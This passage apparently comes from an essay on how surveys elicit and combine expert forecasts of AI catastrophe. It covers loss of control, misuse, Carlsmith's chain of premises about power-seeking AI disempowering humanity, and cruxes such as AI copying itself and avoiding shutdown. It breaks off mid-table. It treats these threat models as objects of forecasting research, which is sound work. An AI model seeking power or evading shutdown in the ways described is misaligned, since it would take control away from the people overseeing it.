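The catastrophe forecasts also combine loss of control, misuse and accidents. The cybercrime forecasts come much closer to measuring misuse alone, since fraud and theft are deliberate. The FBI reported losses of nearly $21 billion for 2025, about twice the figure for 2022. Experts expected losses to grow by about $25 billion by 2031 even if AI progress is slow, and by another $24 billion if it is rapid. Many panellists named deception with AI, including deepfakes and personalised messages, as a main cause.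 Those who forecast high losses argued that AI helps attackers more than defenders.

Rapid progress multiplies the risk of catastrophe by five and cybercrime by only one and a half, but this doesn't show that capability matters more for control than for misuse. Cybercrime is already common, so it has much less room to multiply than an event that has never happened. To compare beliefs about control and misuse, a survey would need to ask about the same amount of harm from each cause at each level of capability.

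Another difficulty is that the answers to the Institute's question about democracy don't show how much rapid AI progress adds to the risk. Two of the world's ten largest economies, China and Russia, count as authoritarian in the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. With no assumption about AI, the median expert expected that number to stay about the same through 2040. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that it will reach four or more, and a 5% chance of five or more. The first forecast is a best guess at the number, while the second is the probability of an unusually bad result. Someone who expects the number to stay at two may also see a considerable chance of four, even without assuming rapid progress.

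Panellists who expected more backsliding argued that rapid progress strengthens the tools of surveillance, censorship and repression, which is a belief about misuse by governments. But a democracy could also collapse because AI had put millions of people out of work, without any ruler using AI against them. A follow-up question about why respondents expect backsliding would distinguish these two causes.

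### The same design applied to the economy

Karger and colleagues used nearly the same three scenarios in their study of AI's economic effects, and they also asked for forecasts with no assumption at all. From October 2025 to February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average. These are some of the economists' medians:

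| Outcome | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | No assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual growth of the US economy, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Share of working hours assisted by generative AI, 2030 | 8.0% | 12.9% | 24.2% | 10.1% |
| Workers' share of economic output, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% | 50% |

The economists expected rapid AI progress to raise growth noticeably, but on average they gave it only a 14% chance. Without assuming any scenario, they forecast growth of 2.5%, which is close to the recent average, so that forecast alone could suggest that they think AI hardly matters. The row on working hours shows why the researchers told people that the scenarios describe capability and not adoption. Even with AI that outperforms every freelance programmer, economists expected it to assist with less than a quarter of working hours in 2030.

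Because respondents also gave each scenario a probability, their answers have to fit together. On average, economists gave slow progress 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. Weighting the three growth forecasts by these probabilities gives

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

which matches the forecast they made without an assumption. The same sum for working hours gives 12.6%, not 10.1%. This doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent, because a few very high answers can pull apart medians and averages, so researchers have to check each person's answers separately.

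Karger and colleagues did this with automatic checks. The most useful one tests the range of the answers. If someone forecasts growth of 2% for slow progress, 3% for moderate and 4% for rapid, their overall forecast can't be 5%, because one of the three scenarios has to happen. Other checks flagged scenario probabilities that didn't add up to 100%, forecasts that were probably typos, and effects in the opposite direction from what over 85% of participants expected. The researchers wrote to the experts and superforecasters whose answers were flagged, and told them they could leave the answers alone if they reflected their real beliefs. This matters because a person can hold an unusual view without contradicting themselves.

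The team then removed forecasts that still fell outside the possible range. This left 64 of the 69 economists in the results for growth, but only 261 of the 401 members of the public, who hadn't been able to correct their answers. The medians changed little. Economists' growth forecast for rapid progress, for example, went from 3.5% to 3.3% after the corrections and removals. But a survey that drops a third of its public sample may no longer represent the public, because people who find probabilities difficult may also differ in their views of AI. An online questionnaire could flag the contradiction immediately and let people fix it.

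These checks suit questions about risk even better. If a respondent puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%, 2% and 6% in the three scenarios, their general answer must lie between 1% and 6%. Because these are probabilities, it should also equal their weighted sum, apart from rounding. A general answer of 15% would mean that the respondent either misread a question or thought of different dangers when answering the general one.

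Two people can pass every check and still imagine different AIs. Each scenario covers research, software, creative work and robotics, so one economist may have pictured excellent software and clumsy robots while another pictured both at their best. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics would then be disagreement about capability. Karger and colleagues think this effect was small, because people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. They add that respondents could also differ over how far AI would exceed the rapid scenario's minimum. A narrower description, such as the one about office jobs, leaves less room for these differences but describes less of what AI might do.

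### ESPAI's question that assumes HLMI

ESPAI held capability fixed more simply, with a question about outcomes once HLMI exists. Grace and colleagues found an average probability of 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes, well below the 16.2% for the broad extinction question, which doesn't assume HLMI.

This is the wrong way round. Most people who fear AI presumably fear very capable AI more than the weaker kind, so assuming that HLMI will exist should raise their estimate, or leave it alone if they were already sure of HLMI. Suppose that everyone gave HLMI a 90% chance of ever existing and treated the two outcomes as the same. If x is the risk in a world without HLMI, then

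0.9 × 9% + 0.1 × x = 16.2%

so x = (16.2% − 8.1%) / 0.1 = 81%. Respondents would have to believe that AI which never reaches HLMI has about a four in five chance of wiping out or disempowering humanity, while AI which does reach it has a 9% chance. If everyone gave HLMI only a 50% chance, the risk without it would still have to be 23.4%. And if they gave it more than about 92%, no possible value of x would work.

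The looser outcome should have received a higher figure, so it doesn't explain the gap unless many people don't consider disempowerment extremely bad.

The answer format is a likelier cause. The two medians were the same, and the share of people who answered 10% or more was only slightly lower for the HLMI question, so most of the gap must come from the highest answers. At least a quarter of those who saw the broad extinction question answered 19% or more, whereas only one in ten put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at 25% or more. A pessimist asked only about extinction can write 50% without considering other outcomes. When the same person has to divide 100% among five outcomes, they see "extremely good" on the list, remember that AI might also cure diseases, and have to take points from the other outcomes to allow for it.

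The format may not explain the whole gap, though. In the 2022 round, the average for extremely bad outcomes was 14%, compared with 15.7% for the broad extinction question. Only 149 people answered the extinction question that year, so the 1.7-point gap could be off by about four points in either direction. It was still probably smaller than the 7.2-point gap in 2023, even though AI Impacts had kept its questions almost the same.

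A wording experiment with four groups could show whether the gap between ESPAI's 9% and the 16.2% comes from assuming HLMI or from the answer format. Two groups would assume HLMI and two would not, and in each pair one group would give a single probability while the other divided 100% among five outcomes. Until someone does this, the 9% is best compared with answers to the same question in other rounds. The gap probably reflects the different answer formats rather than a belief that HLMI would make the world safer. Since the same people answered both questions, anyone with the individual answers could also count how many gave a lower risk with HLMI than without it.

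### When rapid progress is a clue and when it is a cause

LEAP's panellists said what they would expect if rapid AI progress happened, not what they would expect if somebody caused or prevented it. Their forecasts therefore don't show that governments could cut the risk of catastrophe this century from 10% to 2% by slowing AI down.

Learning that progress was rapid also tells people something about the world that produced it. Suppose Gina thinks governments are equally likely to regulate AI strictly or loosely. She gives rapid progress a 10% chance under strict rules and a 40% chance under loose ones. If progress is rapid, she puts the risk of catastrophe at 2% under strict rules and 12% under loose ones. On hearing that progress was rapid, she should conclude that loose rules are four times as likely as strict ones, so her risk estimate is

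0.8 × 12% + 0.2 × 2% = 10%

Now suppose instead that a lucky discovery brings rapid progress whatever the rules are. Gina learns nothing about regulation, so both kinds of rules remain equally likely:

0.5 × 12% + 0.5 × 2% = 7%

The other 3 points come from what Gina infers about governments when she hears of rapid progress, not from AI's capability. The difference would go the other way if she took rapid progress as a sign of peaceful cooperation between countries. She would then give a lower risk on hearing of the progress than on hearing that a discovery had caused it.

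LEAP's cybercrime forecasts show some of this. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, yet the median expert's forecast for losses in 2026 was 24% higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. Since AI in 2030 can't cause fraud in 2026, experts must have reasoned that a world on course for rapid progress already looks different, probably because its AI is improving faster now. That is a sensible way to forecast, but it means the gap between the scenarios isn't simply the effect of better AI in 2030. The Institute says only that its scenarios help to "partially identify" the risk that rapid progress adds.

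Karger and colleagues give the same warning about jobs. The median economist expected 55.0% of US adults to be working or looking for work in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 59.2% if it is slow. The 4.2-point difference is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs attributable to AI. They explain in a footnote that worlds with rapid progress probably differ from worlds with slow progress in other ways too, so the gap isn't a clean measure of AI's effect.

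The researchers avoided this problem in another part of the survey, where participants predicted the effects of six policies. They told participants to judge each policy in isolation and ignore the political or other conditions under which a government might adopt it. Universal basic income shows why this was necessary. Economists expected $1,000 a month for every adult to reduce the share of people in the labour force by 2 points in 2030. Some respondents wrote that rapid progress would make such a policy inevitable. Someone who learned that the US had adopted a basic income might therefore suspect that AI had already destroyed a lot of jobs, and so expect a fall of more than 2 points.

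ESPAI has a question of this kind about the speed of AI progress. Grace and colleagues asked what global rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity's future, and told them to assume that any change in speed "affects all projects equally". About 35% chose slower progress, 38% faster and 27% the current speed. Without that assumption, someone might have opposed a slowdown only because they expected careful companies to obey it and careless ones to race ahead.

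Questions about an imposed change are harder to answer because people have to imagine a world that differs from their own in only one way. In another part of ESPAI, researchers estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with half as much of various inputs, such as funding or training data. Far more people than expected answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question. A designer should choose between the two kinds of question based on the decision the survey will inform. An insurer estimating its losses if AI advances quickly needs the ordinary forecast, while a government considering whether to slow AI down needs to know what the slowdown itself would change.

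### What a scenario suggests about safeguards and actors

Even a careful description of capability can change people's beliefs about other things. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, studied this problem in experiments where people read different versions of an imaginary situation. Two versions are information equivalent if they lead respondents to different beliefs about the feature of interest but the same beliefs about the background. Random assignment makes the groups comparable but doesn't guarantee information equivalence, because the situations they imagine may still differ in several ways.

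In their main experiment, 3,080 Americans read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons. Some versions called it a democracy and others said it was not one. Respondents then said whether they would support an attack on it and answered what the researchers call placebo questions, about background features such as its region, wealth, religion and alliances ten years earlier. If the word "democracy" changed only beliefs about the country's present government, it should not have affected those answers. In the basic version, it changed the answers about all ten features. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mostly Christian country allied with the United States, so their reluctance to attack it might have had little to do with democracy.

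The same thing can happen when a survey describes AI. Told that AI outperforms everyone in 2030, one respondent may assume that two American companies own it and another that anyone can download it. The first will worry less about terrorists and more about the companies. Respondents may also assume different safeguards. In LEAP's written explanations, some panellists expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws before AI could kill 10% of humanity, so their low answers reflect trust in governments as well as beliefs about AI.

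News can shift such assumptions too. The median LEAP expert gave even odds that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to the Anthropic models Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Because the models were already on the market, this didn't count as restricting an initial release. But a panellist who answered a week later might have imagined a much more active government in both scenarios.

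A designer has to decide which of these assumptions to hold fixed. If governments pass laws because AI is advancing quickly, those laws are an effect of rapid progress and belong in any estimate of its full effect. But a scenario about capability shouldn't change what people believe about laws that already existed. Placebo questions for an AI survey should therefore be about the time before the scenario's progress. After respondents read about AI in 2035, for example, the designer could ask them how many companies were developing leading models in 2026 and how strictly governments regulated them. If people who read about HLMI answer differently from people who read about office work, the description has changed their beliefs about more than capability.

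Dafoe and colleagues tested three remedies. The simplest, telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a particular country in the news, made almost no difference.

Another remedy was to state the background details. When the description specified the country's alliances and trade, people's beliefs about these and closely related matters, such as joint military exercises, differed less between versions. Their beliefs about the country's region, wealth and religion still differed widely. An AI survey could likewise state that three American companies have such systems and that the safety laws of 2026 still apply. The biological risk study did something similar when it asked about the same capability with and without safeguards.

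Adding details has limits because long descriptions tire people and some combinations are hard to believe, such as AI that does every job better than humans while no government has passed a new law about it. Details can also strengthen unwanted associations. Dafoe and colleagues point out that setting their story in the Middle East would strengthen the link that people see between democracy and religion. A similar problem could arise if the leading systems in an AI scenario belonged to a government, because respondents might then guess from the level of capability whether that government was American or Chinese.

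The remedy that worked best was to make the feature of interest depend on chance within the story, which the researchers call an embedded natural experiment. All respondents read about a fragile democracy in which an officer shot at the president. In one version the bullet hit the president's head and the army took over. In the other it hit the shoulder and democracy survived. Where a bullet lands says very little about a country's wealth or religion, and most of the differences in background beliefs became much smaller, including those about alliances and trade. For AI, a designer could write:

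> In 2030 a company can afford to test only one of two equally promising methods for training AI, so it picks one at random. That method produces [a system that does every task better and more cheaply than human workers / a system slightly better than those of 2029].

Both versions describe the same company, country and laws, and the draw gives respondents no reason to imagine different ones. The draw also makes the question about an imposed change, because the progress comes from luck rather than loose regulation.

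But the answers to such stories apply only to situations like the one described. A single company that leaps from ordinary AI to HLMI may be much harder to control than an industry that gets there gradually, so this version could produce higher estimates than LEAP's. Chance events in a story can also affect answers in unintended ways. People might have opposed attacking the democracy because they felt sorry for its wounded president. To check, Dafoe and colleagues wrote another version in which the officer shoots at a dictator, whose death brings democracy, and the estimated effect of democracy was similar. Even a lottery may not keep background beliefs equal if the story omits a detail. In a study of subsidised childcare, employees in the story won or lost a place by lot, but the description didn't say how many places there were. Some background beliefs differed between the groups, perhaps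 because winners assumed that the firm offered many places and losers that it offered few.

Every design in the democracy experiment showed that people are less willing to attack a country they believe to be a democracy, so a scenario that changes background beliefs doesn't always give the wrong answer. An affordable approach for an AI survey is to give most respondents the plain description and a random subsample the lottery version. If HLMI raises the estimated risk by about the same amount in both versions, hidden assumptions about laws and owners probably don't account for most of the increase.

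## Combining the answers and locating disagreement

Once respondents have judged each danger on the assumption that very capable AI exists, a researcher can combine their answers into a total risk. Suppose Hana thinks there is an 80% chance that such AI will arrive this century. If it arrives, she sees a 5% chance of catastrophe through loss of control and a 3% chance of catastrophe through misuse. She sees no risk from weaker AI.

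Adding 5% and 3% gives 8%, but this counts twice any future in which both things happen. With L for loss of control and M for misuse, the rule is

P(L or M) = P(L) + P(M) − P(L and M)

If the routes are independent, so that a catastrophe by one makes a catastrophe by the other neither more nor less likely, the quickest method is to work out the chance of escaping both and subtract it from 1. Hana's total is then

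0.80 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.97) = 0.80 × 0.0785 ≈ 6.3%

Other assumptions give different totals:

| Assumption | Risk if very capable AI arrives | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| The two never happen together | 8% | 6.4% |
| They are independent | 7.85% | 6.3% |
| Half of misuse catastrophes also involve loss of control | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| All misuse catastrophes also involve loss of control | 5% | 4.0% |
| They are independent, and weaker AI carries a 2% risk | 7.85% | 6.7% |

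The last row uses the 2% that LEAP's median expert gave for slow progress. It makes little difference to Hana's total, because she gives AI only a 20% chance of staying weak.

Loss of control and misuse are unlikely to be independent, since a careless government probably makes both more likely. Suppose Hana thinks careless and careful governments are equally likely. Under a careless one she gives 9% for loss of control and 5% for misuse, and under a careful one 1% for each. These still average 5% and 3%, and her total is 6.2%, so the shared cause hardly matters. It matters more whether one event can count as both, as when terrorists release a system and then find they can't stop it. This overlap matters a great deal when the probabilities are higher. If Hana had answered 50% and 30%, her total could be anything from 40% to 64%.

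Extinction raises a further problem because it can happen only once. Someone who answers 3% for misuse may mean that misuse has a 3% chance of killing everyone before anything else does, in which case the researcher should add the figures. Or they may mean 3% if nothing else goes wrong first, which calls for the independent formula. A designer can avoid the problem by offering routes that exclude one another:

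> Suppose companies have built such AI. How likely is each of these?
>
> (a) A catastrophe that somebody causes deliberately, using AI that they control throughout.
>
> (b) A catastrophe that nobody intended, because people could not stop the AI.
>
> (c) A catastrophe that begins as a deliberate attack and then escapes the attackers' control.

The researcher can simply add these three answers. Accidents with controllable systems would need a fourth.

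### Which answer makes two totals differ

Ivo gives very capable AI a 40% chance, loss of control 20% and misuse 3%. His total is 9.0%, not far from Hana's 6.3%, though two of their three answers differ greatly.

A researcher can measure how each disagreement affects the total by swapping one answer at a time. If Hana adopted Ivo's view of capability, her total would fall to 3.1%. If she adopted his view of control instead, it would rise to 17.9%. Their totals look similar only because these two differences offset each other.

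The effect of a swap in percentage points depends on the order of the swaps. Ivo's view of control adds 11.6 points to Hana's total if she adopts it first, but only 5.8 if she has already adopted his view of capability. In either order, his view of capability halves the total and his view of control multiplies it by about 2.9, so it is better to report disagreement about a chain of probabilities as factors.

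### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) split one route to existential catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming all the earlier ones were true. The route is loss of control over AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion. In 2023, superforecasters working with the company Good Judgment gave their final probabilities for the same premises.

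| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, people can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than tempting ones that will | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
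| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six multiplied together | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The premise about building the systems is a capability belief, and the one about incentives concerns what people will want to build. The premises about difficulty, damage and disempowerment all concern control: whether it is hard, whether developers use unsafe systems anyway, and whether anyone corrects the failure in time. The last premise is a value judgement, since a person may think that a future run by AI could still be good. Carlsmith left out misuse, where AI gives power to the wrong people, so his 5% estimate covers only part of AI risk.

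The superforecasters put higher probabilities than he did on the first three premises, which gives a 42% chance that all three hold, compared with 21% by his figures. Their probabilities for the later premises were lower. The figure for disempowerment was lower by a factor of eight, and those for trillion-dollar damage and for whether disempowerment is a catastrophe were each lower by a factor of about two and a half. Someone who saw only the totals, 5% and 0.2%, might well have guessed that the superforecasters doubted AI would become powerful, or thought it would be easy to align. Whether disempowerment is a catastrophe is a value judgement, and leaving it out shrinks the gap between the totals from a factor of 25 to a factor of ten.

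Carlsmith warned readers not to put much weight on his own numbers. When he tried low and high estimates for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By May 2022 he had raised it above 10%.

### When the product and the direct estimate disagree

The superforecasters also gave an overall probability that all six premises are true. It was 1%, about five times the product of their answers.

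This doesn't prove that any of them was inconsistent, because the table multiplies medians, and each median may come from a different person. Suppose one forecaster gives two premises 10% and 100%, another gives them 100% and 10%, and a third gives both 10%. The median for each premise is 10%, so the product of the medians is 1%. But the forecasters' individual products are 10%, 10% and 1%, so the median product is 10%. A researcher should multiply each person's answers first and then take the median.

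Some of the gap could also come from real inconsistency in the forecasters' answers. They may not have fully imagined a world in which all the earlier premises were true, or may have been reluctant to give a direct answer as low as 0.2%. Good Judgment asked them whether the product of their answers differed much from the figure they would have given directly, and in which direction. Every survey that splits a risk into separate questions should include this one.

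The same project yields a third figure. The superforecasters gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070 and a 6% chance that, if it did, out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. The product is 2.4%. This figure doesn't contradict the 1% figure, because its deadline is 130 years later and it defines the AI differently. But a journalist could report any of the three figures as what superforecasters think.

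### Do long chains push totals down?

Yudkowsky argued in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that splitting an event into stages can make almost anything look unlikely. His example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, or about 2% overall. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while the estimate from prediction markets was 74%.

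Yudkowsky blamed three errors. People don't adjust the probabilities of later stages enough for the surprising success of earlier ones. They forget that some stages can be bypassed. They also prefer middling probabilities, so each stage they add lowers the combined probability.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applied this criticism to the six premises. He pointed out that anyone who tries to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step about 50%. The final estimate will then be about 1.5% with six steps and 12.5% with three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. When Soares tried the exercise himself, he got 77% with three steps and 69% with six, even though he was watching for this effect.

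Carlsmith anticipated part of this. His appendix reduces the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and their product is again about 5%. The match is weaker support than it looks, because he deliberately kept the two versions consistent. Someone who had never seen the longer chain might have given the three premises higher probabilities.

Soares also objected that the chain treats catastrophe as requiring many things to go wrong, and survival as requiring only one of them to go right. He sketched the reverse, in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy and researchers are competent about safety. Assigning these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions held, for example if a mediocre research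 community solved an easy problem. He thought that some arguments do have many necessary steps, and that the skill lies in dividing them at the real uncertainties. He also thought AI risk had at least three steps that reasonable people could doubt separately.

Jeff Kaufman (2016) defended the method more generally in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's estimate of the chances of cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) an "absolutely ridiculous" example of the fallacy. Kaufman answered that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier steps and could find no plausible way around those steps. He agreed that it is hard to imagine having been surprised several times already. But he pointed out that businesses routinely estimate how many visitors will become customers by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works much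 better than guessing the final rate.

Those businesses can check each rate against past customers, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check against. The comparison therefore supports multiplying well-measured rates more than multiplying guesses. For a survey of AI attitudes, the chain is more useful for finding where people disagree than for producing the total. If the total matters too, the designer can randomly assign respondents to a direct question, a three-step version or a six-step version. If the median product were lower in the six-step group than in the three-step group, the difference would show how much the extra steps lower the total.

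### Do lists of routes push totals up?

Listing separate ways for something to happen raises the probability people give it, an effect psychologists call unpacking. If a respondent considers eight routes to catastrophe and gives each a 5% chance, the combined probability is 34% if the routes are independent. The same person might have answered 10% to a single question about catastrophe. The higher mean for the version of ESPAI's extinction question that specifies human inability to control AI may be a milder example of this effect.

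Kaufman had this problem in his own cryonics estimate. The first version had so many categories for "other" causes of failure that together they gave a 75% chance of failing for some unlisted reason. He later merged and reduced them. He noted that someone who puts the chance of going to war at 50% can't also put war with Russia and war with China at 50% each unless they expect the two wars to happen together.

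A chain can even exaggerate a risk if every step is a chance to survive. Max Harms, another researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, imagines somebody who estimates humanity's chance of surviving superintelligence in each of the next hundred years and gives a cautious-sounding 99% every time. Multiplied together, those estimates imply a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone.

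His example comes from a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog had reviewed the book and split extinction or disempowerment by misaligned AI into five stages: somebody builds superintelligence (90%), ordinary training doesn't align it (30%), better methods don't either (30%), nobody shuts it down after a near miss (40%), and the AI can defeat humanity (80%). Multiplying these gives 2.6%. The blogger knew about the multiple-stage fallacy but said he hadn't committed it, because each figure assumed the earlier stages had happened. He added that people also make the opposite mistake of forgetting to multiply the steps an argument needs.

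Harms objected that the blogger had used general caution to set probabilities for very specific situations and had left out other routes, including gradual disempowerment. The blogger did estimate misuse separately, at 8%, about three times his 2.6% for misalignment. Together, the two estimates give a risk of about 10%, whether the outcomes are mutually exclusive or independent. Anyone who quotes the 2.6% as the blogger's estimate of AI risk therefore leaves out about three quarters of that risk and overlooks misuse, his main fear.

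A questionnaire that asks about loss of control as a chain of steps and misuse as a list of separate questions could create such a difference by itself. Splitting runaway AI into six steps would tend to lower the estimate for it, while asking separately about terrorists, criminals, companies and governments would raise the estimate for misuse. Using the same number of steps for both routes makes the biases more nearly equal but doesn't remove them.

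### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worried experts

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI risk and asked them to find out why (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)*). Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and the other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in effective altruism had suggested the concerned experts. The organisers picked people for their disagreement, so the groups don't represent forecasters or AI researchers in general.

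Over eight weeks, participants read, made forecasts and debated in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. These were their median forecasts:

| Forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
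| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Participants' views hardly converged. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed this to new attention to AI risk from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4, not to the sceptics' arguments.

Powerful AI meant AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains. If the catastrophe could come only from such AI, dividing each group's final forecast by its probability that such AI will be developed gives a conditional risk of about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The capability answers therefore explain almost none of the roughly 170-fold disagreement.

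Beliefs about capability still matter, though, at a higher level than the question described. Rosenberg and colleagues list four main sources of disagreement:

- How long it will take before AI is *far* beyond humans in every relevant domain.
- How often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction.
- Whether killing every living human would remain difficult even for advanced AI.
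- How well society will respond to the dangers.

Some sceptics also thought AI would need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or expected that a long tail of tasks would still require people. A survey that asked about no level of capability above "powerful AI" would have found agreement and missed these differences. A designer who finds such agreement should ask about at least one higher level before ruling out capability as the source of disagreement.

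The displacement dates are four centuries apart, but they are hard to interpret. Ryan Greenblatt, commenting on the results, asked whether AI would count as having displaced people if they chose to follow advisers that truly served their interests, or if humans slowly turned themselves into artificial minds. Someone who expects either to go well could give an early date without expecting any loss of control.

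Over a thousand years the groups came much closer, at 30% and 40%. The concerned participants placed most of their risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole period. But the thousand-year question also covered different outcomes. These were extinction that AI caused intentionally, unintentionally or through misuse, a halving of the population through misalignment, and very low human well-being through misalignment, accidents or misuse. The 2100 question covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years. The sceptics' figure could therefore have risen from 0.12% to 30% because of the extra 900 years, the milder outcomes or the question's format, since listing outcomes separately may push the total up. The thousand-year figures also mix control and misuse, so they can't show that the groups agree about either.

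Other differences went beyond AI. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans, such as those of large mammals on most continents. Concerned participants were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, which sceptics doubted were very useful for forecasting. So a long chain of premises may itself put off the people whose disagreement the researcher wants to understand.

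These differences need not lead to different policies. Several sceptics called their own figures worryingly high, and one participant thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should get the same response as a 25% chance.

### What an event would tell each side

The 22 participants also looked for cruxes, which are events that would change their forecasts for 2100. Most cruxes were about what might happen by 2030. A crux has a high value of information if learning whether it happened would, on average, change a person's forecast a lot. The value is low if the event would transform the person's view but almost certainly won't happen, or if it is likely but would barely affect their view.

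Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 25% and gives some event a 20% chance. If it happens, the risk falls to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the risk rises to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to the present figure, as they must:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

One way to put a number on the event's value is to measure uncertainty as entropy, which is highest for a 50% chance and zero for a certainty:

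H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A 25% risk has an entropy of 0.811. The news will change this to either 0.335 or 0.878, with a probability-weighted average of 0.769. The expected reduction is therefore 0.042, or about 5% of the original entropy. An oracle who revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all of it. In the matching example, a sceptic starts at a 1% risk. An event with a 20% chance of happening would raise the risk to 3.37%, and its absence would lower the risk to 0.41%. By the same calculation, learning whether this event happens is worth about 9% as much as the oracle, although it moves the forecast by far fewer percentage points. Both results fit the finding that at least half of each group had a crux worth at least 5–10% as much as the oracle.

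An event can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer, for instance by doubling everyone's estimate. The organisers therefore also calculated how much each crux should narrow the gap. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For the median pair of participants, learning the answer should reduce the gap from 22.7 points to about 21.5, or by roughly 5%, and most of the disagreement would remain after almost anything they could learn by 2030.

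The two groups mostly wanted different evidence. The best cruxes for concerned participants tended to be about alignment and alignment research, while those for sceptics tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power harmfully. AI's near-term economic effects and many measures of its progress were weak cruxes for both groups. Most AI news is about capability, and such evidence would apparently do little to resolve the disagreement between these participants.

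### Questions from conditional trees

A conditional tree starts with a forecast, such as the chance of extinction from AI, and branches according to whether some earlier event happens. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether building such trees leads to better questions. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which plausible events would shift their estimates, then turned the answers into 75 questions precise enough to score. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of the risk that AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100.

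The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 had a higher value of information than any of the popular questions. Among questions about events due by 2030, those from interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative of all 23 questions, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, had 6.3% of the value of an oracle, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question.

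The topics were different too:

| Topic | Questions from interviews | Popular questions |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of AI | 36% | 48% |
| Society, politics and the economy | 24% | 33% |
| Alignment | 20% | 12% |
| Harms from AI | 20% | 7% |

So somebody who borrows questions from forecasting websites will probably learn a lot about capability beliefs and rather little about the others.

The sample of eight forecasters is very small, and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forecasts were made very quickly. Superforecasters preferred questions about concrete harms, while experts preferred questions about alignment or advanced capabilities. Because all the experts in the study were worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, this difference could be due to either their profession or their level of worry.

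In one of the trees, experts thought extinction was more than twice as likely if AI systems did something like freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. This surprised a reader, because such a warning might equally have frightened governments into acting. The Forecasting Research Institute replied that only four to six experts had judged each event, and that this kind of warning might not provoke much of a response. In the adversarial collaboration, concerned participants expected less risk after a series of warnings that involved large numbers of deaths or great damage. The question "Would a warning from AI make you more worried?" is therefore too vague. Researchers have to describe the damage in the question, and should follow up by asking what respondents expect governments to do about it.

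Writing 75 questions takes more work than most surveys can afford, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two per interview. A general survey could manage with one event for each belief. For Hana, whose total risk is 6.3%, the answers might look like this:

| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
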